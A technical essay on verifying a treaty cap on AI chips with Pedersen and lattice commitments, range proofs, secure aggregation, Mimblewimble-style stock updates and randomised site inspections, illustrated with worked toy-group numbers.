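The toy facility with 7 chips and blinding factor 33 would publish 193 and 480. A rival who had found that a is 78 could raise 480 to the power 78 to get 115, which is h^33. Dividing 193 by 115 gives 482, which is 64^7, so the rival learns that the facility has 7 chips. A state that knows a could read every count on file this way.

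ElGamal needs an additional proof that V_i and W_i contain the same r_i, because otherwise the pair could fix a different number from the one in the range proof. It also doesn't protect the range proof, since a quantum prover could forge a Bulletproof about an ElGamal commitment too. But it does prevent a state from opening a commitment to a different number. If inspectors asked a state to open a commitment to −50,000 chips at an invented site, the state would have to reveal that number.

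Forgery is more serious than disclosure on the day it happens, because a state with 300,000 chips could keep passing the check under a cap of 200,000. A rival that read the 2027 counts in 2045 would learn about chips scrapped years before, though it might still want to know which sites grew and when. A government would worry about disclosure when declaring its own chips and about forgery when verifying another state's, and under a mutual cap it does both.

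Pedersen commitments are probably the better choice because of when a quantum computer could do harm. It would let someone forge Pedersen proofs only in rounds held after it was available, and the parties can change the scheme when they see such machines coming. Changing the scheme would not protect old ElGamal commitments, because a rival who had archived them could use the machine to read the values they hide.

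This argument is weakest against a machine built in secret, because forged proofs would leave no trace and the machine's owner would have no reason not to use it. The parties could reduce the risk by deriving fresh bases for each round from a seed that nobody knows beforehand. The machine would then have to find a new exponent before each round's deadline. However, no one could combine commitments from different rounds.

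Lattice commitments could avoid the choice, because their hiding and binding both rest on problems that no known quantum method solves quickly. Their blinding factor is a list of small numbers, and binding depends on the size limit. In a miniature version modulo 101, the commitment to a count v with blinding list (a, b) is the pair (17a + 42b, 5a + 9b + v). A site with 7 chips and the list (1, −1) publishes (76, 3). If the entries must be −1, 0 or 1, this pair opens only to 7. If entries of 2 were also allowed, the list (2, 1) would open it to 85.

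Adding the commitments also adds their blinding lists. A second site with 12 chips and the list (1, 0) publishes (17, 17). The sum of the two pairs is (93, 20), a commitment to 19 with the list (2, −1). A verifier of the sum has to accept the entry of 2, which it would reject from a single site. With five facilities the entries can reach 5, and with 1,023 facilities they can reach 1,023. Real schemes use much longer lists and larger moduli, and their designers leave room for a planned number of additions. The product rule therefore holds only approximately, and a treaty would have to set the maximum number of commitments in advance.

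In *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions*, Yeoh, Boddu and colleagues at JPMorganChase (2026) show how this works in a system for banks. Before an account can spend, its owner adds up the commitments for all the account's transactions, including the new one, and proves that the committed balance is not negative. A chip treaty needs the same proof for the headroom. The usual proof that someone can open a lattice commitment guarantees only that the blinding list becomes short after multiplication by a small factor. Yeoh and colleagues add a proof that the list itself is short.

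Proofs that use only hash functions, such as STARKs, should also resist quantum computers. Ramanan and colleagues tested one on the same task as a Bulletproof. Its default settings gave about 100 bits of conjectured security, though stronger settings reach 128. These proofs work better with hash commitments than with Pedersen commitments. A treaty could start with Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs, name a lattice-based or hash-based replacement, and specify what would trigger the change.

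### Size and speed

Wang and colleagues compare the sizes of four proofs with transparent setups. Flashproofs, the least familiar of them, accepts longer proofs for larger ranges in return for cheaper checking. The sizes are in bytes, for a single number:

| Bit length | Bulletproofs | Bulletproofs+ | SwiftRange | Flashproofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 482 | 386 | 353 | 385 |
| 16 | 546 | 450 | 481 | 513 |
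| 32 | 610 | 514 | 610 | 738 |
| 64 | 674 | 578 | 738 | 994 |
| 128 | 739 | 643 | 867 | 1,444 |

SwiftRange reportedly verifies about twice as fast as Bulletproofs. Its proofs grow faster as they cover more numbers, because each doubling of the count adds four elements instead of two. One proof covering the five facilities and the headroom would take about 992 bytes, compared with 800 for Bulletproofs.

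Measured results depend on the curve, the code and the machine, so the times below, from four different tests, give only an idea of the scale:

| What the prover sends | Size | Time to check | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproof for one 64-bit number | 688 bytes | 3.9 ms | Bünz and colleagues, 2018 |
| Bulletproof for one 64-bit number | 675 bytes | 2.51 ms | Christ and colleagues, 2024 |
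| Encrypted number with Bulletproof, linking proof and signature | 924 bytes | 1.2 ms | Ramanan and colleagues, 2026 |
| Lattice transaction with 1,024 kinds of asset, average for each | 1.87 KB | 0.37 ms | Yeoh and colleagues, 2026 |

The two Bulletproofs at the top contain the same 21 elements. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) reports 672 bytes for a third version, which uses a curve whose points take 32 bytes each instead of the 33 on Bitcoin's curve.

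Published comparisons of the speed of Bulletproofs+ and its predecessor, Bulletproofs, disagree slightly. Wang and colleagues quote its designers' own tests, in which a 64-bit Bulletproofs+ proof took 6.2% less time to make and 5.8% more time to check. In Monero's code, Noether found Bulletproofs+ about 10% faster for making a typical proof and around 1% faster for checking a single one. These differences are too small to matter for a treaty.

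Proofs that resist quantum computers are much larger. Christ and colleagues found lattice range proofs starting at about 5.9 KB for 32 bits, so six separate ones for the realistic example would take about 35 KB. In the comparison by Ramanan and colleagues, the package with a STARK was 18,803 bytes, compared with 1,981 for one with Halo2, a general-purpose system that needs a ceremony. If a declaration with 1,024 numbers took as many bytes per number as the banks' transaction takes per asset, it would be about 1.9 MB, which an inspectorate could easily store.

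Specialists in AI verification often object that zero-knowledge proofs require too much computation. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes security hardware on AI chips instead, partly because cryptographic methods "remain egregiously expensive in the context of AI".

The objection holds for proofs about what chips compute. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that it takes close to 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed one input correctly. Proving one step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The prover has to account for every intermediate value, which for one step with a 7-billion-parameter model adds up to about 2.9 TB of graphics memory over the course of the proof.

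A proof about the cap involves no AI calculation. In the realistic example it covers six 32-bit numbers, or 256 bits after padding. By the formulas in *SwiftRange*, making a Bulletproof of that length takes about 2,600 group exponentiations, and checking it takes 535. At the speed Christ and colleagues measured, the check would take at most about 10 milliseconds, and about 1.3 seconds for 1,023 facilities. Ammann and Dalrymple point out that blockchains, which have driven progress in these proofs, have vastly less data to verify than AI does. The amount of data in a list of chip counts is much closer to that of a payment than to that of a training run.

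## Making the proof when each operator knows only its own count

So far, the declaring state has known all five counts. If five competing companies each run one facility and will not share their counts, each can still publish a Pedersen commitment to its own count with a range proof, and anyone can combine the commitments into the headroom commitment D. But nobody knows that D contains 14,250, and the prover must know both that number and its blinding factor to make a range proof for D. Tari Labs describes the same problem in hidden payments, where the receiver cannot make the range proof for a new amount without the full blinding factor.

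### Handing the openings to a national authority

The simplest solution is for every operator to send its count and blinding factor to a national authority. The authority recomputes each commitment, so an operator can't report one number and publish a commitment to another. It can then make the aggregated proof for the counts and the headroom.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses the same division for federated learning, in which many devices train one model without handing over their data. The devices publish commitments, and only the aggregator, which adds up their contributions, receives the openings.

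The operators learn nothing about each other, but the authority holds the complete list of counts, so one leak would expose every company. This arrangement probably suits countries where a regulator already collects the figures.

### Masks that cancel

The authority needs only the sum of the counts and the sum of the blinding factors. Operators can supply both without revealing their own numbers if each pair secretly agrees on two random masks, one for the counts and one for the blinding factors. One member of the pair adds the masks and the other subtracts them. With the three toy facilities, modulo 101:

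| Operator | Count | Masks | Sends | Blinding factor | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +40 +75 | 26 | 5 | +62 +20 | 87 |
| 2 | 7 | −40 +9 | 77 | 33 | −62 +88 | 59 |
| 3 | 20 | −75 −9 | 37 | 18 | −20 −88 | 11 |
| Sum | 39 | 0 | 39 | 56 | 0 | 56 |

The authority adds what it receives, gets 39 and 56, and checks that 64^39 · 122^56 equals 208, the product of the three commitments. It now knows that D contains 11 with the blinding factor 45, so it can prove the range. *TAPAS* (2026), which adds up private data with two servers, uses this check to stop one server from misreporting the sum to the other.

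The masking technique also comes from federated learning. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), each user sends the server a public key, the server passes the keys on, and every pair of users uses them to derive its masks. Operators could exchange keys through the authority in the same way, but they would need to authenticate them, because an authority that substituted its own keys could remove the masks.

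*The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2026) puts the number of shared keys for N users at N(N − 1)/2, so five operators need ten. If the authority conspired with the operators of facilities 1, 3 and 5, it could remove every mask except those between facilities 2 and 4, and would learn only those two facilities' combined count of 26,050 chips. Four conspiring operators could find the fifth operator's count by subtracting their own from the total, and no method that reveals the total can prevent this.

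If one operator sends nothing, its partners' masks don't cancel and the sum is meaningless. Phones in federated learning often lose their connection, so the standard protocol includes a recovery step. *DisAgg* (2026) explains that the server must ask all remaining devices for pieces of the missing device's secrets. Five companies with a legal duty to report can start again with fresh masks instead. Recovering a sum without the missing operator wouldn't help them, because that operator's commitment is still part of D.

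If an operator sends a false number, the check against 208 fails but doesn't show which operator sent it. *Armadillo* describes an earlier protocol in which each device also commits to its mask. In the toy example, operators 1 and 2 would publish and sign 64^40 · 122^62 = 369, and operators 1 and 3 would publish and sign 64^75 · 122^20 = 82. Multiplying operator 1's commitment by these two values, 242 × 369 × 82, leaves the remainder 195. Since 64^26 · 122^87 is also 195, operator 1 sent the right numbers.

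### Secret allowances

If even the national total must stay secret, the cap can be divided beforehand into secret allowances, one per operator, that add up to K. Each operator then proves that its count is no higher than its allowance.

An authority could hand out the allowances. In the toy example, it gives the operators allowances of 15, 10 and 25 chips with the blinding factors 30, 50 and 21, and publishes the commitments 311, 394 and 515. Because the blinding factors add up to 101, which is 0 modulo 101, the commitments multiply to g^50 = 76. Anyone can check this and conclude that the allowances add up to the cap.

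Operator 1 divides its allowance commitment by its count commitment and gets 311/242 = 370, a commitment to its 3 unused chips with blinding factor 25. It knows both the number of unused chips and the blinding factor, so it can make the range proof itself. If all the counts and unused allowances are non-negative and add up to K, the counts alone cannot exceed K. As before, the ranges must be small enough that the sum cannot wrap around.

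For the realistic example:

| | Allowance | Count | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility 1 | 45,000 | 41,200 | 3,800 |
| Facility 2 | 20,000 | 18,750 | 1,250 |
| Facility 3 | 100,000 | 96,000 | 4,000 |
| Facility 4 | 10,000 | 7,300 | 2,700 |
| Facility 5 | 25,000 | 22,500 | 2,500 |
| Total | 200,000 | 185,750 | 14,250 |

All five can make their proofs. Suppose facility 2 then buys 1,500 chips. It now holds 20,250, which is 250 over its allowance, so its proof fails. The state owns 187,250 chips, 12,750 below the cap, but it can't show this because facility 2 can't use the other operators' unused allowances.

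Operators could trade allowances. If facility 3 gives 1,000 chips of its allowance to facility 2, the two companies publish a commitment to 1,000. Anyone can then multiply facility 2's allowance commitment by it and divide facility 3's by it, which leaves the product of all the allowance commitments at g^K. *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1993) describes a similar method for databases, in which each site keeps to a local limit so that it need not consult the others before every update, and the sites can move the limits later without ever breaking the overall constraint. For chips, though, a company that asks a rival for more allowance reveals that it is expanding.

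Setting the first allowances is also difficult, because whoever sets them needs a rough idea of the counts. An equal split would give each operator 40,000 chips, and facilities 1 and 3 would fail immediately.

The methods differ mainly in what the authority learns:

| Method | The authority learns | The verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Openings | every count | that the total is within the cap |
| Masks | the total | that the total is within the cap |
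| Allowances | every allowance | that each operator is within its allowance, and so the total is within the cap |

### One proof from several parties

Operators can publish separate range proofs for their counts. They can also make one aggregated proof together, which is shorter, using a protocol that Bünz and colleagues designed for payments with several senders. A dealer, who may be one of the parties, combines the messages. Rust Digger's *range proof protocol* documents a software version in which each party has its own bases and its own position in the list:

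1. Each party sends its V_i, together with its own A and S, the commitments to its bits and its noise. The dealer multiplies all the A values together, does the same with the S values, hashes the results with the list of V_i, and returns the challenges y and z.
2. Each party forms its polynomials and sends its own T_1 and T_2. The dealer multiplies these in the same way and returns the challenge x.
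3. Each party sends its parts of t̂, τ_x and μ and its sections of the vectors l and r. The dealer adds up the parts, joins the sections end to end, and runs the halving argument alone.

With 32-bit counts, each party sends 2,304 bytes, mostly l and r. Bünz and colleagues also describe a version in which the parties run the halving argument jointly. They send less data that way but need an extra exchange for every halving, so five operators have little reason to use it.

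The dealer sees every party's section of l and r, but the noise hides the bits, and each party's messages amount to a separate zero-knowledge proof. Bünz and colleagues therefore call the protocol secure against honest-but-curious parties, who follow the rules but study everything they receive.

A dishonest dealer could do more by tricking a party into using the same noise twice. It could claim that the connection failed and ask again with x = 4 instead of 3. In the toy Bulletproof, the third entry of l would then change from 1 to 2, which would reveal the noise and therefore the bit. A dealer that sent x = 0 would remove the noise in one step.

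Operators should therefore see all the messages, compute the challenges themselves and never answer twice with the same noise. The *bulletproofs 4.0.0* library on docs.rs enforces the last rule by making each stage of the protocol unusable once the operator moves to the next, so code that repeats a step doesn't compile.

One faulty contribution makes the whole proof fail. The dealer can find it by checking each party's share with almost the same equations that a verifier uses, and Rust Digger suggests blocking the party at fault. A payment can go ahead without that party, but a blocked operator's chips would still count towards the cap, so the state would have to compel the operator to take part.

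### The headroom has no owner

The joint protocol works because each party's range proof is independent of the others. The headroom depends on every count. In the toy example, the cap is even and the total of 12, 7 and 20 is odd, so the headroom's lowest bit is 1. No operator can work this out from its own count. The higher bits also depend on carries.

Under the masked sum, the authority knows the headroom and can join the protocol as a sixth party. The resulting proof is 800 bytes, like the one a single prover would make. Under allowances, each operator joins with two numbers, its count and its unused allowance. The ten numbers are padded to sixteen, which makes the proof 864 bytes, and nobody learns the total.

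Later work would let operators prove the headroom directly. In secure multiparty computation, parties split their secrets into random shares and compute on them. Operator 1 could split its 12 chips into 40, 70 and 3, which add up to 12 modulo 101, and keep one share. Parties can add shared numbers without exchanging messages, but they must communicate to multiply them, and finding the bits of the headroom requires multiplication.

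*Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs*, by Ozdemir and Boneh (2022), used this approach to make general-purpose proofs about secrets that several parties hold. On a fast 3 Gb/s link, joint proving with protection against a cheating minority took almost no longer than proving by a single party. *Collaborative CP-NIZKs*, by Alghazwi, Bontekoe and colleagues (2024), extended the approach to Bulletproofs, whose original joint protocol does not cover general statements. The parties' shares carry authentication codes, so an honest party can detect tampering even if all the others cheat. A cheater can still stop the proof, so any of the five companies could block the state's declaration.

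Privacy is also at risk when the statement is false. *Malicious Security in Collaborative zk-SNARKs* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that parties can end up computing a proof from secrets that don't satisfy the statement, and that such a proof can leak honest parties' inputs. No single party knows beforehand whether the statement is true, as Goel (2025) points out in *Collaborative zk-SNARKs*. The operators would have to compute jointly whether the headroom is negative and stop if it is, in which case they would all know that their country had exceeded its cap.

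Garg and colleagues also found that the usual protections against cheating are not safe in general when applied unchanged to joint proofs. For several common proof systems, they showed that the extra protections are unnecessary if most parties are honest. Five rivals may not want to assume that most of them are honest, and Goel lists the dishonest-majority case as an open problem.

The masked sum is much simpler and probably enough for most states, since a government that has accepted a cap will usually want to know its own total.

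### Checking that a commitment went in unchanged

An operator also needs to know that the authority submitted the operator's commitment unaltered. An authority that holds the openings could replace operator 1's 242 with 376, a commitment to 2 chips with the same blinding factor, and make every proof for the smaller number. An authority that issued the allowances could also substitute a commitment of its own, because it knows the opening of the allowance. Under the masked sum, the authority could compute 376 without knowing the opening, by dividing 242 by 64^10, and could even prove the apparent headroom of 21. But it could not make the range proof for 376, because it would not know the count and the blinding factor inside.

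Each operator can protect itself by signing its commitment together with the date, checking that it appears in the published list, and recomputing D. The verifier rejects any entry without a valid signature. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* notes that signatures require a register of eligible signers' keys and reveal who took part. If operators want to stay anonymous, it suggests group signatures, which show only that some registered member signed but can still expose a member who submits twice.

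If the states keep their declarations confidential, the foreign inspectorate can publish a hash of the list it received. Each operator can then hash the list the authority showed it and compare the two hashes.

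## Updating the commitments as chips arrive, move and retire

A list of signed commitments covers the chip counts on a single day. By the next declaration round, the facilities will have received new chips, scrapped some and sent others elsewhere. If the state committed to every count again and made a new proof about the cap, that proof would be as good as the old one, but inspectors who had counted the chips at a site last year could not connect the new commitment with what they saw. Payment systems that keep amounts secret faced a similar problem, because money also comes and goes.

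### How a hidden payment balances

A Bitcoin payment uses up one or more coins (inputs) and creates new ones (outputs). Usually one output goes to the receiver and one returns to the sender as change, and whatever is left over is the fee. Poelstra writes in *Blockstream Releases Confidential Assets* that the security of any such ledger depends on everyone being able to check that the right people authorised the payment and that it did not change the total supply of money. When the amounts are public, checking the supply takes one addition. Adam Back suggested in a 2013 forum thread that the addition could also work on hidden amounts, and Maxwell built confidential transactions from that idea.

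In the toy group, suppose a sender has a coin worth 12 with the blinding factor 5, so its commitment is 242. She pays 7 with the factor 33, which gives the commitment 193. After a public fee of 1, she has 4 left in change. She chooses the factor 73 for the change, because 33 + 73 equals 5 modulo 101, and gets the commitment 339. Anyone can now multiply 193 × 339 × 64, where 64 represents the fee, and find that the remainder is 242, the input's commitment. This shows that the payment created no money, without revealing the hidden amounts.

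The factors don't have to cancel. If the sender gives the change the factor 20, the change commitment is 115, and the outputs and fee multiply to 100. Dividing 242 by 100 gives 573. The amounts still balance, so 573 is a commitment to zero and therefore a pure power of h, 122^53. The sender knows the leftover factor, 53.

She can prove this with a Schnorr signature, which is the Schnorr protocol with a hash in place of the verifier's challenge. With the random number 10 and the challenge 3, she sends 329 and 68, and the check passes because 122^68 and 329 × 573^3 both come to 512. If she had taken 6 coins in change instead of 4, the quotient would have been g^(−2) · h^53. She would then need a single exponent of h that gives the same number, and finding one is as hard as finding a discrete logarithm. Maxwell adds that the hash must include the commitment. Otherwise a cheater could choose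 the signature first and then solve for a commitment to fit it.

Monero needs the leftover factor because it also hides who is paying. The sender lists her coin among several that belong to strangers. If the factors cancelled exactly, anyone could find hers by trying each one until the amounts balanced. In *Ring CT for Monero*, an early draft of the design, the sender keeps the leftover factor and proves that one of the listed coins balances, without showing which. Noether and Mackenzie's *Ring Confidential Transactions* (2016) has her prove in the same step that she holds the spending key for that coin, since two separate proofs could refer to different coins.

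Confidential transactions first ran in 2015 on Elements, an offshoot of Bitcoin, and Blockstream built its Liquid network on the same software. Monero introduced hidden amounts in January 2017 and made them compulsory that September. Bünz and colleagues report that in early versions, a payment with two outputs and 32-bit amounts took 5.4 KB, of which the range proof took 5 KB and everything else, including the commitments, about 400 bytes. Monero later moved to Bulletproofs, and in August 2022 to Bulletproofs+, as CoinDesk's *Monero’s Privacy-Focused Crypto Protocol Upgrade Is Now Live* (2022) reported.

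### Mimblewimble

Poelstra (2016), in *Mimblewimble*, recounts that in August 2016 someone using the pseudonym Tom Elvis Jedusor shared a document in a Bitcoin research chat. It described a payment system in which the leftover factor has an additional use.

In *Mimblewimble*, Jedusor (2016) noticed that blinding factors can replace the keys that authorise spending, because only someone who knows a coin's factor can create a balanced payment that spends it. This fails if the factors must cancel, because the sender can then work out the receiver's factor from her own. So the receiver picks a random factor for his new coin, which leaves a remainder that only he knows, and he signs with that remainder.

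Computers on the network can also delete the records of spent coins. If one payment creates a coin and a later one spends it, the coin's commitment appears once among the outputs and once among the inputs, so the two cancel. The computers keep only the unspent coins, the amounts of newly issued money and a small record of each payment's leftover factor, and these must still balance. Jedusor estimated that Bitcoin's history, then about 80 GB, would shrink to 30 GB even with hidden amounts.

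Poelstra found that the document contained one mistake and no security arguments. Fuchsbauer, Orrù and Seurin (2018) later analysed the system formally in *Aggregate Cash Systems*. Fuchsbauer and Orrù summarise the result in *Non-interactive Mimblewimble transactions, revisited*, writing that nobody can get an unbalanced payment accepted without computing discrete logarithms, provided the range proofs are strong enough. The cryptocurrencies Grin and Beam use Mimblewimble, and Litecoin has added a version of it.

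### The stock equation

For one facility and one round, the balance is

new count = old count + arrivals − retirements.

Suppose facility 5 receives 3,000 chips and retires 1,200. It publishes a commitment In_5 to 3,000 and a commitment Out_5 to 1,200, each with a fresh blinding factor. Anyone can then compute the commitment to the new count:

V_5′ = V_5 · In_5 / Out_5.

The facility knows the new blinding factor, which is the old one plus the factor in In_5 minus the factor in Out_5. The verifier updates the headroom commitment D in the opposite direction, multiplying it by Out_5 and dividing it by In_5.

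| | Old round | Change | New round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility 5 | 22,500 | + 3,000 − 1,200 | 24,300 |
| Total | 185,750 | + 1,800 | 187,550 |
| Headroom | 14,250 | − 1,800 | 12,450 |

The operator will also want to count the chips in the building from time to time and commit to the result. The leftover factor then proves that the count agrees with the books. In the toy group, a facility with 12 chips receives 6 and retires 2:

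| | Chips | Blinding factor | Value modulo 607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old count | 12 | 5 | 242 |
| Arrivals | 6 | 40 | 346 |
| Retirements | 2 | 9 | 478 |
| New count according to the books | 16 | 36 | 292 |
| New count according to the stocktake | 16 | 20 | 483 |

Dividing 483 by 292 gives 565, which is 122^85, and the facility signs with 85. If the stocktake had found only 14 chips, the facility could not have produced a valid signature. It would have had to find the 2 missing chips or record them as a loss.

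All the new numbers need range proofs, since an arrival of −3,000 chips would be an unreported retirement. Maxwell notes that a payment that merges several amounts into one needs no range proof for the result, because the inputs were already in range. By the same logic, a facility that retired nothing could skip the proof for its new count. But rivals could infer from the missing proof that it had retired nothing, so it is better to require the same proofs from every facility.

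If only facility 5 publishes In and Out commitments, rivals learn that the other four sites had no deliveries. Each site should therefore publish both in every round, committing to zero where nothing happened. With five sites, the aggregated range proof covers fifteen numbers (arrivals, retirements and new counts) plus the headroom. The total of sixteen is a power of two, so the proof needs no padding. The proof takes 864 bytes and the ten In and Out commitments take 320.

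A cap should also hold between rounds. If a state has room for 1,000 more chips, receives 3,000 in May and retires 2,500 in June, it is over the cap for a month, but its July declaration shows a total under the cap. The treaty can close this gap by counting every delivery before any retirement, which is the worst case. In the earlier example, the verifier divides the old D by In_5 alone and gets a commitment to 11,250. A range proof for this number shows that the state stayed under its cap throughout the round. It can replace the proof for the new headroom, because retirements only add room. A state close to its cap would then have to retire old chips in one round and take delivery of their replacements in the next.

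Using fresh bases in every round defends against a secret quantum computer, but it would break the equation unless the state also committed to its old counts under the new bases and proved that both sets of commitments contain the same numbers. Switching to lattice commitments would cause a different problem, because their designers allow for a limited number of additions and each update uses some of them.

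A state that joins the treaty ten years later can check the whole record with one calculation. It multiplies the opening commitments by all arrivals since, divides by all retirements and compares the result with the product of the current commitments. Everything in between cancels, as in Mimblewimble. The parties should still keep the intermediate rounds. Jedusor accepts that a negative amount could have existed in the deleted history, because the final balance shows that someone has since destroyed it. This is good enough for money, where users care about the supply today. But a state that exceeded its cap for two years has broken the treaty even if it later returned below the cap, and only the proofs from those years can show whether that happened.

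### Moving chips between facilities

If facility 3 sends 2,500 of its 96,000 chips to facility 4, the two sites publish one commitment M to 2,500. The verifier divides V_3 by M and multiplies V_4 by M, so the commitments now contain 93,500 and 9,800. M cancels in the product of all the commitments, so neither the product nor D changes. The state needs new range proofs for the two counts and for M, but not for the headroom.

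In the toy group, suppose the site with 20 chips sends 5 to the site with 7. The commitment M, made with the blinding factor 50, is 356.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Facility 1 | 12 chips, 242 | 12 chips, 242 |
| Facility 2 | 7 chips, 193 | 12 chips, 117 |
| Facility 3 | 20 chips, 288 | 15 chips, 335 |
| Product | 39 chips, 208 | 39 chips, 208 |

Facilities 1 and 2 now hold 12 chips each, and their commitments still look unrelated.

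The total stays correct even if the two sites lie about the size of the shipment. If facility 3 sends 2,500 chips to facility 4 and both sites record 2,000, facility 3's recorded count is 500 too high and facility 4's is 500 too low. An inspector who counts the chips at either site will find the error, but the state gains no room under the cap.

A shipment could be subtracted from one site's count and never added to another's, either by accident, as when a lorry travels overnight, or because a state does it on purpose. A committed receipt prevents both. After counting the delivery, the receiving facility signs and dates M, the commitment to the number of chips shipped. The verifier accepts a division by M at one site only if another site has multiplied by the same M. Any departure without a receipt must be recorded as a retirement, for which inspectors can demand evidence.

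A lorry is carrying 2,500 chips from facility 3 to facility 4. If facility 3 counts the chips until it has the receipt, an inspector who visits while they are in transit will find 2,500 fewer chips than its commitment contains. It seems cleaner to treat the road as another facility. The chips move from facility 3's commitment to the road's when the lorry leaves, and to facility 4's when it arrives. Each site's commitment then always matches what is in the building, and the national total doesn't change.

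Exports can work the same way if both states belong to the treaty and use the same bases. The exporting state divides its commitment by M, the importing state multiplies its own by M, and each can see that the other has recorded the shipment. Only the two governments would know the shipment's size.

Matching entries reveal which sites exchanged chips, so rivals could learn, for instance, that facility 3 regularly supplies facility 4. To hide this, each site can commit to its departures and arrivals separately, with unrelated blinding factors. The state then proves only that the country's total departures equal its total arrivals, by signing with the blinding factor left over when one total commitment is subtracted from the other. Mimblewimble mixes payments together for the same reason. Inspectors could no longer trace a single missing shipment, so they might prefer the plain receipts.

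### Reusing a blinding factor

An operator who reuses each site's blinding factor in every round reveals how the site's chip count changes. When the toy facility goes from 12 chips to 16 with a blinding factor of 5 both times, its commitment changes from 242 to 454. A rival who divides the new commitment by the old one cancels the powers of h and gets 343, which is 64^4, so the rival knows that the facility has gained 4 chips.

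If facility 5 reused its blinding factor, the ratio of its successive commitments would be g^1800, and an analyst could find the exponent by trying fewer than two thousand candidates. Each commitment would still be perfectly hiding on its own, and a larger group wouldn't help because the exponent would be just as small. If the facility kept reusing the factor, a rival would have the site's complete growth curve after a few years, and could use one outside estimate of its size in any year to work out the chip count in all the others.

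Inspections make reusing a blinding factor more dangerous. When facility 5 opens its commitment to 22,500, it reveals the blinding factor to the inspectors. If the facility uses the same factor in a later commitment, they can work out the new count without its consent. They can do the same with any earlier commitment in their files that used that factor.

The factors must be independent of each other, so adding 1 to the factor in each round doesn't solve the problem. If the toy facility used the factor 6 instead of 5, it would publish 151 for its 16 chips. The ratio would then be 570, and a rival who suspected that the factor had gone up by 1 could divide 570 by 122 and get 343 again.

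When the verifier computes the new commitment from the stock equation, In_5 and Out_5 automatically add fresh blinding factors. The operator's software is more likely to reuse a blinding factor at a stocktake, when it makes a commitment from scratch.

### Where the comparison with money fails

Proving that a payment ledger balances is enough to prove that the money supply is right, because coins exist only in the ledger. In Jedusor's Mimblewimble, for example, new money enters as explicit amounts in each block. A balanced ledger is not enough to prove the total number of chips, because chips come from factories and work whether or not anyone has recorded them.

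Suppose facility 5 receives 3,000 chips but records only 500. After subtracting its 1,200 retirements, its books show 21,800 chips, and the national total appears to be 185,050. Every range proof passes and the stock equation holds, but the state owns 187,550 chips. To catch this, the verifier needs arrival figures from someone other than the state, such as delivery counts signed by the manufacturer.

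The incentives are also the reverse of those in a payment system. A thief there wants the ledger to show more money than it should, so designers concentrate on preventing amounts from appearing out of nothing. They hardly need to worry about coins that disappear, because a user who destroys a coin loses it. A state under a cap gains when chips disappear from the ledger but keep running. It might claim to have retired 10,000 worn-out chips and move them to an undeclared site. The cryptographic checks would pass, just as they would for an honest retirement.

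In Mimblewimble, whoever knows a coin's blinding factor can spend the coin, so its owner has good reason to keep the factor safe and a buyer will insist on a proper record. Chips don't create the same incentives. An operator who loses the factor for 7,300 chips can still use all of them, and a company that buys chips for cash from another operator can switch them on without any commitment.

Payment systems also start from an empty ledger, whereas a chip treaty would start with the 185,750 chips the state already has. The equation cannot check that opening figure. If the state leaves out 20,000 chips on the first day, every later total will be 20,000 too low, however carefully it records its deliveries. The first declaration therefore needs the most thorough inspection.

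## Connecting the committed counts to real chips

A valid range proof shows only that the committed counts add up to no more than the cap. If facility 3 has 116,000 chips but its committed count is 96,000, the state owns 205,750 chips, 5,750 over the cap, and the proof still passes. It also passes if the 20,000 extra chips are in a sixth data centre that the state left off its list.

Inspectors can find a false count by visiting the site. If a site isn't on the list, they have no commitment to compare with, so they need other evidence, such as chip makers' sales records, satellite images or tips from intelligence agencies.

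### Opening commitments at random sites

To check a site, inspectors have the operator open its commitment and then count the chips. Without a visit, opening the commitment shows only the number the operator wrote down. The inspectorate should pick the sites after the state has published all its commitments, because a state that knew the choice beforehand would lie only about the other sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites as a precedent an arms-control treaty that allowed a limited number of highly structured inspections, in which inspectors mostly counted specific hardware.

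Suppose f of a state's N sites have false counts and inspectors open n sites at random. The chance that they miss every false one is

(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with f factors in all.

With 40 sites, 4 of them false, and 10 openings, a false site escapes if it is among the 30 that stay closed, so the chance of missing all four is 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 = 0.30. The inspectors catch at least one with a probability of 70%. Other cases with 40 sites:

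| False sites | 5 opened | 10 opened | 17 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% | 43% |
| 2 | 24% | 44% | 68% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 90% |
| 8 | 69% | 92% | 99% |

A cheating state is least likely to be caught if it falsifies the count at only one site. If inspectors open ten sites every quarter and the false count stays at the same site, they have a 68% chance of finding it within a year. But by the end of that year they will also have opened about 68% of the honest sites, so most of the counts will no longer be secret.

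Inspectors can improve their odds by favouring sites that could hide many chips. They can identify these sites by electricity use, since the committed counts are hidden and might be false. Facility 3's load of about 100 megawatts suggests roughly 100,000 chips. Before visiting, the inspectorate can ask the state to prove that V_3 contains a number between 80,000 and 112,767. This takes one 15-bit range proof on V_3 / g^80000 and reveals little that the inspectorate hadn't already estimated. If the state had committed to only 60,000 chips at Facility 3, it could not produce the proof, and inspectors would go there first.

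But power is only a rough guide. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. A mixture of old and new chips also makes the estimate less precise, because old chips use more energy for the same work.

### Comparing two counts without publishing either

If the operator opens its commitment, the inspectors learn the number that went into the proof, but it will rarely match their own count exactly. Some servers will be out for repair, and nobody can open every server in a large data centre. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring large training runs, assumes that one inspector can verify at least 1,000 chips a year. At that pace, facility 3 would take one inspector up to 96 years, though counting alone would be faster because Shavit's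 figure includes reading each chip's logs and looking for tampering. Inspectors will probably count racks and open a sample of them.

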